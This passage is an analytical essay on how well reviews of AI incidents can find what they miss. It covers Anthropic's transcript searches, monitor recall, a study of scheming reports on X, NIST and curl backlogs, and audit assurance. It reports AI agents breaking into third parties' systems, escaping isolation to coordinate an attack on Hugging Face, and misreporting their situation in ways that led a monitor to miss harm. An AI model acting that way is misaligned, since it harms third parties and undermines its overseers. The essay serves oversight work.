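Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) acknowledges that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the gap had also made the problem appear to have started about three months later than it did.

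The missed incident was probably not the worst of the four, and Anthropic is less concerned about it than about the other three. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model got into a third party's machine and viewed one person's personal information, but only after trying eight times to abandon its task. However, nobody could have known in July that the missed incident would be milder.

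Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training exercises, and the logs of agents working under other agents. A filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts. Reading these at one minute each would have taken about 85 people a year, so Claude reviewed them instead. The company reports finding the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

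Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the larger search, although *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), The Next Web's account of the assessment, makes it appear that the search uncovered them. The search's new finding was that there were no other incidents as serious, and the reliability of that finding depends on the search's recall.

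### Records that nobody searched

The January incident was in a set of records that Anthropic had left out of its July search, so a perfect reader of the 141,006 transcripts in that search would still have missed it.

Anthropic chose the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its beliefs about internet access were unreliable, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had initially known the environments were open to the internet.

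To catch an omission like this, reviewers can compare the list of records they searched with a list made for another purpose. Bills for computing time would show roughly how many runs took place. Network logs would show which test machines had contacted outside addresses, even if nobody believed they could. Anthropic said in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

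The larger search made omissions less likely by including almost anything that might be relevant. Still, Anthropic drew up the list, and other organisations hold some records of its models' behaviour. Its September assessment doesn't cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Every organisation that runs such tests has to search its own files. On August 31, METR (2026) reported only that it had done an "initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its tests.

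Sometimes the records that reviewers normally search are missing. Anthropic uses automated filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The same fault turned off the log of flagged messages. Anyone who checked that log would have seen no warnings from about 133 million exchanges, and might have concluded that nobody had asked for such help.

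Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations, and the Russian technology site iXBT describes the result in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 reread everything and flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use, but Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made other, unknown problems more likely. That inference is right, because a company that finds one gap in its records by chance should raise its estimate of how many others there are.

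### Records that were searched but not flagged

Even when a search includes a record, the filter or the reader may miss it. Anthropic's filter selected 1.9% of the 481 million transcripts for the next stage, and the other 472 million or so went no further.

The search caught all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. If it catches each serious case independently with probability *r* (its recall), the chance of catching all four is *r*⁴. That chance is 66% at 90% recall, 13% at 60% recall, and 5% at about 47% recall. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only a recall below about 47%. Anthropic may well have caught nearly everything, but the result is also consistent with a search that misses half of the serious cases.

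The bound is based on the four incidents rather than their seven runs because four of those runs attacked the same target in the same test, and a search that caught one of them would very probably catch the rest. Counting each run as a separate success would raise the bound to 65%.

Even 47% is too high, because the calculation treats the four incidents as a random sample of all serious cases. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the larger search, and all four involved the internet access that its filter looked for. Three had also turned up in the July search, which suggests that they were among the easier cases to find.

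The absence of new cases is more informative, at least about incidents that resemble the known ones. If there had been five more of these, a search with a recall of only 47% would have had about a 4% chance of missing them all (0.53⁵). It is therefore unlikely that many break-ins of the same type remain undiscovered. The result is much weaker evidence about other types of incident. If a model damaged something on the company's internal network, its transcript might contain no sign of internet access, and the filter would then have excluded all such transcripts, however many there were.

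The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's models had used various misconfigurations in its internal test environments, but had not compromised anything outside those environments.

Reviewers could also test the unflagged transcripts by reading a random sample. Suppose they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong. If 0.1% of all the unflagged transcripts contained a serious case, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample would therefore rule out a rate above 0.1% with about 95% confidence. (This is an example of the rule of three, a statistical shortcut by which *n* clean draws rule out a rate above about 3/*n*.) But a rate of 0.1% among 472 million transcripts would still allow about 470,000 serious cases.

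A larger random sample would not help much. To be 95% sure that fewer than ten serious cases remained, reviewers would have to read 26% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 122 million. To be equally sure that none remained, they would have to read 95% of them.

Random samples are much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. When Anthropic overhauled its training exercises in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks. If 10% of exercises are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty exercise.

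### Better ways to check a search

Planted cases measure recall more directly. Someone outside the search team mixes transcripts of serious misbehaviour into the real ones, without telling the searchers which they are, and counts how many the search catches. If it catches all of them, the number of plants determines how much recall the test supports at 95% confidence:

| Planted cases, all caught | Recall is at least |
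|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Anthropic already has a source of such transcripts, because it recreated parts of the incidents in simulations to study them. It reports that in one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. But 299 versions of one scenario would count for little more than one case, just as the four runs against the same target do. The planted transcripts should vary, and a separate team should write some of them, because the searchers can't plant a type of case they haven't thought of.

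A second, independent search lets reviewers estimate how many incidents both searches missed. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all incidents, there are about 25 in total, because 15 is 60% of 25. Together the teams found 23 different incidents, which leaves about two undiscovered.

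Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method works only if the two searches tend to miss different things. If both teams filtered for web addresses, their lists would match closely, and the estimated number of missed cases would be close to zero even if both had missed many. A second search of Anthropic's tests would be more useful if it started from network logs or from unexplained intrusions that other companies had reported.

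Reviewers can also sample where serious cases are most likely. All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular built. Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from Irregular's tests. Finding no serious cases in a random sample of 3,000 of these would put the upper limit for the 20,000 below 20 serious cases, compared with 470,000 when the sample comes from the whole collection. That sample would not cover other companies' tests, so it would be sensible to do most of the reading where past cases cluster and some everywhere else.

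Some of that reading should have no particular target. The UK AI Security Institute systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts from its tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages of text. It looked for anything that affected the quality of the tests, such as models refusing tasks or failing to use their tools properly, and for distinctive ways in which models failed. A filter for web addresses would not have helped with this. Such reading can give reviewers ideas for their next filter.

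### A search of public posts

Anthropic could search complete records, but outsiders usually have only what people choose to publish. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop.

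They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model screened the posts. Its instructions were that it was far better to include a borderline post than to miss a relevant one. It passed 183,420 posts, or 5.4%.
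3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Its instructions leaned the other way, so that it chose the lower score when unsure. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 items described as transcripts are really posts that might contain evidence, and fewer than 1 in 200 scored 5 or more. The count of 698 incidents also depends heavily on the scoring threshold. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

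To validate the scoring, the researchers had two human experts score 52 posts, then compared nine language models' scores with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the models, Opus 4.6 agreed most with the consensus, at 0.77. That result is respectable but probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to choose the model and to measure its performance.

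The test also doesn't measure what the screening missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report no check of the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model discarded. If one in 10,000 of those contained credible evidence, the screening lost about 320 posts, which is a lot compared with the 895 that survived. Even if they sampled 3,000 discarded posts and found no credible evidence, the screening could still have lost about 3,200. They would need to find none in a sample of about 30,000 to lower that bound to 320.

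Merging posts can also lose cases. The software combined six posts about Claude deleting people's data into one incident, although each described a separate event. The researchers caught this because they checked every group of three or more posts, but they didn't check pairs. They call the check a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as a tool used for it.

Many more incidents were never in the material searched. People who use AI at work may not be free to publish what happened, others don't recognise odd behaviour as worth reporting, and some post on other sites. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data.

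Low recall matters less here than it would for Anthropic's search, because the study aims partly to show that behaviour known from laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use, and a few well-documented cases are enough for that. It can also measure a trend despite low recall, as long as recall stays about the same. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed screening grew only 1.7-fold. But recall may not have stayed the same. The researchers accept that people may have become more inclined to report good evidence, and that wider use of agents could also explain the rise.

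### AI models as first readers

Both searches depended on language models to read what people could not. Outside investigators cannot read everything either. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people had a total of six days at OpenAI and relied partly on AI agents.

Anthropic has published some evidence about the mistakes these readers make. It tested whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. One reads transcripts afterward, mainly to detect sabotage. The other checks each action before a coding agent carries it out.

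| Incident | Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Monitor that checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Probably missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Caught, but only because the model remarked on the harm | Mostly missed; would have blocked 7% of actions |

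Each monitor did badly on a different incident, and together they would have caught all three. Three incidents are too few to estimate recall, but the pattern is a good reason to use two monitors with different instructions instead of running the same one twice.

The monitor that reads transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, and so concluded that no real harm was being done. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor flagged only the model's reasoning. Reviewers could run the monitor on each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

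People at Anthropic made much the same mistake. In July, they wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, after more thorough analysis, they thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. They said they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

A reader can also have excellent recall and still be useless for triage. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have flagged all three incidents almost as soon as the filters processed the instructions, because the tests ask the model to attack something. They would presumably flag most harmless runs of the same tests too. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

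False alarms are a serious problem when real cases are this rare. The 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed included seven known runs with a serious incident. If Claude wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the others, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, or about 1,300 for every real case. Someone then has to check the flags, and a person who has dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row may well dismiss a correct flag too. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on its training exercises as false positives, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Planted cases can also test the people who check the flags, provided they don't know which cases are planted.

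## What does triage do to the cost of review and the backlog?

Triage takes time away from investigations, because someone has to read each complaint or flag before deciding whether to investigate it. Whether triage saves time overall depends on the numbers, as a hypothetical case can illustrate.

A review team has 90 hours a week and receives 100 reports, 8 of them about serious hazards. A full investigation takes 6 hours. If the team takes reports in order of arrival, it investigates 15 a week, of which 1.2 are serious on average, and the backlog grows by 85. After ten weeks, 850 reports are waiting. A report that arrives then will wait almost 57 weeks while the team investigates the ones ahead of it.

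Now suppose a screener spends 15 minutes on each report, or 25 hours a week, and passes ten of them to the investigators. Six of the ten are serious. The investigations take 60 hours, so screening and investigation together take 85 hours. The team now investigates five times as many serious hazards as before, and the time spent per serious hazard falls from 75 hours to about 14.

However, the screener also sets aside 90 reports a week, two of them serious, so 104 serious hazards a year go uninvestigated. The team would struggle to find them later, because its five spare hours a week aren't quite enough for one investigation and only one in 45 of the set-aside reports is serious. Random checks would find about one serious hazard a year.

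Reviewing reports in order of arrival leaves 6.8 serious hazards in the queue each week, while triage leaves two in the set-aside pile. In theory the team will eventually reach the queued hazards, but the wait for a new report grows by more than five weeks every week.

Screening is worthwhile even if the screener is only slightly better than chance. It takes as much time as about four investigations, which leaves enough for almost 11. The team then finds more serious hazards than it did without screening as long as more than 11% of the reports it investigates are serious. If the screener chose at random, about 8% would be serious, the same as among all reports, and the team would find fewer serious hazards than before.

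### Why waits stay long

Reports can wait a long time even when investigators have 90 hours a week for an average of 85 hours of work, because reports don't arrive evenly. In a quiet week the investigators run out of work, and they can't save the unused hours for a busy week, when a queue forms.

In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average wait is the average job length multiplied by load/(1 − load), where load is the share of the available hours that the work takes up. At a load of 50%, the multiple is 1, so a job waits about as long as it takes to do. In the example, the load is 85/90, or 94%, so the multiple is 17. Seventeen six-hour investigations take 102 hours, so a report that passes screening waits a little over a week.

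The table shows what happens when the number of reports changes and the screener still passes one in ten.

| Reports a week | Hours of work | Load | Multiple | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 80.75 | 90% | 9 | About half a week |
| 100 | 85 | 94% | 17 | Just over a week |
| 105 | 89.25 | 99% | 119 | About 8 weeks |
| 110 | 93.5 | 104% | None | Grows without limit |

With 5% more reports, the wait becomes seven times as long. With 6% more, the team can no longer keep up.

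These figures are rough because they come from a model in which reports arrive at random and investigations vary a lot in length. If every investigation took exactly six hours, the waits would be about half as long, though 5% more reports would still make them seven times longer. The figures are also long-run averages, and the wait would take months to reach eight weeks. A manager who checked waiting times a few weeks after the increase might think the team was coping.

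The team can shorten the wait by screening more strictly. If the screener passed eight reports a week instead of ten, the load would fall to 81% and the average wait to about a day and a half. But if one of the two extra reports set aside was serious, the team would miss three serious hazards a week instead of two. The team could also review the most serious reports first, but the others would then wait longer.

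### NIST's vulnerability database

NIST had this problem with its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. Contractors add details to each entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which security teams use to decide what to fix. NIST calls this work enrichment, and until April 2026 it tried to enrich every entry.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how NIST fell behind in analyzing the database's entries. The contract for the analysis lapsed in February 2024, and by the start of June about 13,000 entries were waiting. NIST promised to clear them by the end of September, which would have required about 6,200 analyses a month. NIST has never completed more than 5,000 in a month, and the inspector general estimated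 that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have completed only 5,300. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000.

The backlog grew even though NIST's analysts were working faster. They enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new vulnerabilities that year, about 6,000 more than NIST enriched.

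On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would give priority to three groups of vulnerabilities:

- those on a government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical

Other new entries still go into the database but are labeled "Not Scheduled". NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, so anyone can email to request an analysis, which NIST will schedule if it has the resources.

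NIST also applied the label to every backlogged entry published before March 1, 2026. It acknowledged that it had been unable to clear this backlog and said it might return to some of the entries later. The relabelling immediately reduced the number of entries waiting for analysis, although nobody had analysed them.

A team clears a backlog by looking at each case and either examining it or deciding not to. If the team moves cases to another category without looking at them, it has only reclassified the backlog. NIST did this with its old entries, which it moved by date. In the worked example, the screener reads every report before setting it aside, so the team has cleared its backlog, even though it has missed some serious hazards.

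Relabelling entries also makes the backlog hard for outsiders to track. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, tracked the figures on NIST's public dashboard. The dashboard listed 123,755 vulnerabilities as "Not Scheduled" on April 15 and 46,788 on May 7. Jericho asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST had probably moved them to another category, since it had announced that it would move a large group of entries marked "deferred" in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches. Three of the drops that Jericho recorded were between 18,800 and 20,000 entries each, which is consistent with batches. If so, these were mostly entries that NIST had analysed once and decided not to analyse again, and the fall does not show how much progress it made with new ones.

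The best early evidence about the new rule comes from *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026), which counted 13,441 vulnerabilities published between April 15 and June 15. NIST selected 8,342 of them (62%) for analysis and had analysed 6,759 of those, leaving 1,583 waiting. Bos's company sells enriched vulnerability data, so it benefits if NIST's service looks inadequate, but the figures don't look especially unfavourable to NIST.

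Without the new rule, NIST would have had about 6,700 new entries a month to analyse, far more than the 5,000 it managed in its best month. The rule reduced that to about 4,200, which is still above its 2025 average of 3,500, so the load is probably still high. It is too early to tell whether a second backlog is forming among the priority entries, because some of the 1,583 had only just arrived.

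There is little sign yet that analysis has become faster. According to Bos, the median time to analyse an entry was just under four days in both March, before the change, and May. It fell to about two days in June, but that figure is too low because Bos stopped counting in the middle of the month, and entries still waiting then had no completion time to include in the median.

NIST could also have saved time without selecting fewer entries. The Office of Inspector General found that severity scoring and matching flaws to products took up about 80% of the analysts' time on enrichment, although almost 80% of the organisations that submit vulnerabilities already supplied a severity score. It estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years by doing less scoring. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, was running its own enrichment programme with the same contractor,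 often on the same vulnerabilities. The inspector general estimated that this duplication had wasted about $200,000 since May 2024. In April, NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score. Users lose an independent opinion, but they lose much more when an entry gets no analysis at all. A review team that is short of time should look for duplicated work before it leaves out hazards.

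Triage can also shift work to other people. When NIST doesn't analyse a vulnerability, the people who depend on its database have to analyse it themselves or pay a company that does. If 50 security teams each spend an hour on an entry that a NIST analyst could have finished in an hour, NIST saves one hour and the teams spend 50. Similarly, if a developer defers the complaint about the borrowed access token, each customer worried about its own tokens has to search its own logs, and the developer's accounts will show the time it saved but not the time its customers spent.

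Giving some cases priority doesn't guarantee that reviewers will handle them quickly. NIST told the inspector general that it had always put known exploited flaws first, but it had set no deadline for them. The inspector general considered one weekday reasonable and found that NIST took longer for 34% of the 226 such flaws it checked. The inspector general chose this strict standard after the fact, but federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such a flaw, so a few days' delay matters.

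The inspector general's office also warned that, without a strategy, NIST would soon have a new backlog even if it cleared the current one instantly. NIST is counting on automation to prevent this. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database, as Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

### The NHS stops investigating every serious incident

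Under its 2015 Serious Incident Framework, England's National Health Service required hospitals and other providers to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious", normally within 60 working days. A provider with more serious incidents than usual therefore had to find more investigators, miss the deadline or investigate each incident less thoroughly. The NHS has since dropped this requirement.

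NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and expected providers to adopt it by autumn 2023. The new framework has no "serious incident" category. Each provider writes a plan for which incidents it will investigate in depth and which will get a shorter response, such as a structured discussion among the staff involved. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care.

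The reasoning is much the same as in the worked example, since a hospital may learn more from a few thorough investigations than from many hurried ones. But there don't appear to be national figures comparing investigators' hours or waiting times before and after the change, so its effect on either is unknown. A drop in the number of serious incident investigations wouldn't show that the workload fell, because the category no longer exists. A researcher would have to pick one kind of event, such as a patient's fall that caused a fracture, and compare how long staff spent on it before and after the change, and what they did differently afterwards.

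### curl closes its bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations. A small team handles reports of security flaws. For years it paid rewards for valid ones, through a scheme known as a bug bounty.

The workload of curl's bug bounty was manageable at first. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, an early tally, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, counted 477 reports, about six a month. Of these, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, and the rewards totalled $84,260. Six years into the scheme, Stenberg reported in an update, posted under his username, bagder, that the total had reached 520. Only 11 of those reports were labelled "AI slop" (worthless text generated by AI), and none was waiting because the team had answered every one.

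Then the number of poor AI-written reports rose. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some extent. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that reports had become less frequent, though he thought it was too early to draw conclusions. The fall didn't last. In April he wrote that the rate so far that year was a little over double the 2025 rate. By late May, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

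The reports had also become much better. Stenberg says the worthless ones have practically disappeared since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, since people no longer had a financial reason to send in guesses. But AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, and curl's figures alone can't show how much each change contributed.

The improvement made the team's work harder. A developer can close an invented report as soon as he sees it's wrong, but for a real vulnerability he has to confirm the flaw, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an explanation. In the worked example, this would be like serious reports rising from 8 to 30 a week. Better screening wouldn't help much, because the screener would be right to pass most of them on.

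Stenberg, who was already used to working 50 hours a week, wrote in May that he was working more than ever, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours, and that a growing list of possible security problems is mentally draining. A figure for cost per report includes none of this, but a small team loses much of its capacity if its most experienced reviewer leaves.

The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers rested and did other work on curl that month, and Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. They expected a great many reports when they reopened in August, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability.

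Nobody knows what happened to the reports people would have sent in July. Some researchers may have waited a few weeks to send theirs, since Stenberg wrote in another weekly email that the team was working through an "extensive queue" by September 5. Others may have lost interest or never looked for flaws. Stenberg also said he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

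A team that closes its inbox avoids adding to its backlog but has no record of the reports it missed. That may be a reasonable risk for a well-tested program like curl during a short break, especially since curl continued to support its paying customers. It would be much harder to justify for a developer whose AI agents might be breaking into other people's systems. Such a developer could at least leave an automated form open to collect reports until the staff returned.

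Curl's rules changed again on October 26. People now have to submit flaws of low or medium severity on a public website, and only the more severe ones go through a private channel. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will help with it. The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before it is fixed.

The curl team has also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now treats more of the least plausible cases as ordinary bugs. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed 4. Under last year's standard they would probably have confirmed a few more. This is also a reclassification, but the maintainers considered each report before classifying it,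 which NIST did not do with its old entries. They also set out to fix the ordinary bugs, though 11 were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

### What AI reviews cost

There is very little information about what AI safety reviews cost. Developers don't publish how many hours they spend screening and investigating incidents, and outside reviewers usually publish their findings without saying what the review cost. Rough estimates are possible, but they depend on a handful of cases.

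Screening alone is a large task at the scale AI developers face. Screening 30,000 incidents at 15 minutes each would take the team in the worked example 83 weeks, even if it did nothing else. Grouping incidents with the same cause could shorten this a lot.

Investigations of AI incidents probably also take much longer than the six hours in the example, since METR expects a full one to take weeks or months. Suppose one takes 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time. The team in the example has 65 hours a week left after screening, enough for about 21 such investigations a year, but its screener forwards 520 reports a year. The team would therefore need a much stricter screening rule, or a short inquiry after screening to decide which cases to investigate fully.

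The outside reviews of 2026 were short by this standard. METR's investigators had a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The test of OpenAI's monitoring system took about 240 person-hours, assuming its two testers worked full-time. At that rate, one full-time person could do about eight such tests a year, and there are several large developers, each with many safeguards to test.

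METR relies on donations, including about $17 million it received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a fund associated with the TED conferences. That is a lot for a small nonprofit but little compared with the roughly $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The grant total can't be used to work out the cost of a review, because METR spends much of its money on research into how to measure AI systems' abilities. More money might not buy many more reviews quickly, because few people have experience investigating AI agents and training others could take months, as it did for the NIST contractors who score software flaws.

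Public databases also have a capacity problem. Editors at the AI Incident Database check submissions before publishing them as incidents, and decide whether each one describes a new event or adds to an existing entry. In 2024 they explained why this is often difficult. Some reports leave the cause or extent of the harm uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear whether a series of similar harms is one incident or many. Answering these questions takes time, and a submission stays unpublished until someone has done so.

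The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on how fast the editors work. Some of the increase between 2024 and 2025 may reflect more incidents, and some may reflect more editing, more news coverage or better software for handling submissions. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many submissions arrived each month, how many were still waiting at the end of the month, and how long the published ones had waited. Developers could publish the same three numbers for their own incident logs without revealing anything about the incidents. If they also published the number of cases they had moved to another category without examining them, outsiders could see whether a backlog shrank because reviewers examined cases or because they reclassified them.

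## What can a review conclude when its scope is limited?

A review can skip most hazards and still reach a firm conclusion about the ones it examined. But people may take that conclusion to cover more than the reviewers looked at. For example, they can easily read "We found no serious incidents in the October logs" as "there were no serious incidents".

A narrow review can show that a problem exists, and often how it happened, but it is weak evidence that there are no others. Suppose a developer claims that its agents never use a credential without permission. An auditor who has read 1% of the logs can disprove the claim by finding one access token that an agent used without permission, but finding none in that 1% wouldn't prove it. A narrow review can show how common a problem is only if the reviewers drew their cases at random, or at least know how someone else picked them.

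### What auditors mean by assurance

Financial auditors can't check every transaction, so their profession has standard ways of stating how much a partial check supports. Auditors call their stated confidence in a conclusion "assurance", and international standards recognise two levels of it, "reasonable" and "limited". The standards also allow a third type of work, agreed-upon procedures, which gives no assurance.

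The table applies all three to an invented claim, that a developer wrote down a reason for every safety complaint it deferred in 2026.

| Type of work | What the auditor does | What the auditor may say |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Tests enough of the records to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Mostly questions staff and looks for figures that don't fit | Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the claim is wrong |
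| Agreed-upon procedures | Follows steps agreed with the client, such as opening 50 deferred complaints picked at random | 47 of the 50 had a written reason |

"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the claim. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it is not certainty.

Limited assurance is easy to overrate. An auditor who had barely looked could truthfully say that nothing had come to her attention, so how far readers can rely on that statement depends on the work she did. This is why the standards require her to summarise that work.

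Agreed-upon procedures leave the judgment to the reader. If the 50 complaints were a random sample, a statistician would infer that between about 1% and 17% of all the deferred complaints lack a written reason. The three missing reasons disprove the developer's claim about "every" complaint, but the auditor gives no opinion on whether that matters. Her count also doesn't show whether the other 47 reasons were good, because nobody asked her to check that.

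A scope limitation is a restriction on time, access or questions that stops a reviewer from supporting some conclusion. In a financial audit, the consequences depend on how much the missing evidence could change the auditor's conclusion. If the developer has lost its complaints from March, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which says that the claim is correct except that she could not check March. If the developer won't show her any deferred complaints, she has to issue a disclaimer, which means she gives no opinion. A disclaimer doesn't indicate whether the auditor found anything wrong, although people often read it as a sign that she did.

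These rules do less to address a scope that was narrow from the start. If the developer hires the auditor to check only October, she can give a clean opinion on October, and the other eleven months won't count as a limitation because they were never part of the job. The standards require each engagement to have a rational purpose, which should rule out absurdly narrow ones. But checking only October might have a rational purpose even if that was the only month in which the developer kept good records.

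### Four assurance levels for AI

Financial auditors mostly vary how much they test. Reviewers of AI developers also have to consider how far they trust the company, because it usually holds the only copy of the evidence. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposed a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited period. At AAL-4, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AAL-2 and AAL-3 fall in between, and the higher the level, the less auditors need to assume about the company's honesty.

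After a short audit that relied on records the company selected, an auditor could responsibly say that a system met a stated claim on the dates she examined, provided the records were genuine and complete. An auditor at the top level could drop that condition, and her conclusion would stay current. No outside review of an AI developer in 2026 appears to have come close to that level. The best documented one was short and depended on records the developer supplied.

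### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

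OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, to cover the attack and some activity that led up to it. The researchers had seven questions to answer about that period, including what happened in what order, how the agents worked together, and why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. The work was a little like agreed-upon procedures because the questions were agreed in advance, but the researchers chose their own methods and drew their own conclusions, which they call preliminary.

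A matter can be in scope and still get very little attention. According to METR, virtually all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The first 11 of the 18 days in scope therefore got only a brief discussion. A reader who saw "June 26 to July 13" at the top of the report could easily assume that the researchers had studied late June as closely as the attack itself.

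#### From two days to six

The researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. They wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 to clear up those questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again for August 15 and 16 and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and private reasoning of one agent.

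The extra visits also corrected a misreading. The researchers had at first thought that a term used throughout the agents' messages referred to a phase of some project. They didn't learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the group's work. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have published a worse account of who was directing whom, and they would have had no sign of the mistake in their data.

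This is a good argument for letting reviewers object to their evidence before they publish. Scope limitations are ordinarily stated in the final report, but here the researchers stated theirs in a draft, and OpenAI removed part of the limitation by providing broader data. METR thinks these data greatly strengthened the report and credits OpenAI for providing them. But OpenAI could have declined, and the researchers would then have had to publish with what they had.

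#### Reading 1,300 transcripts

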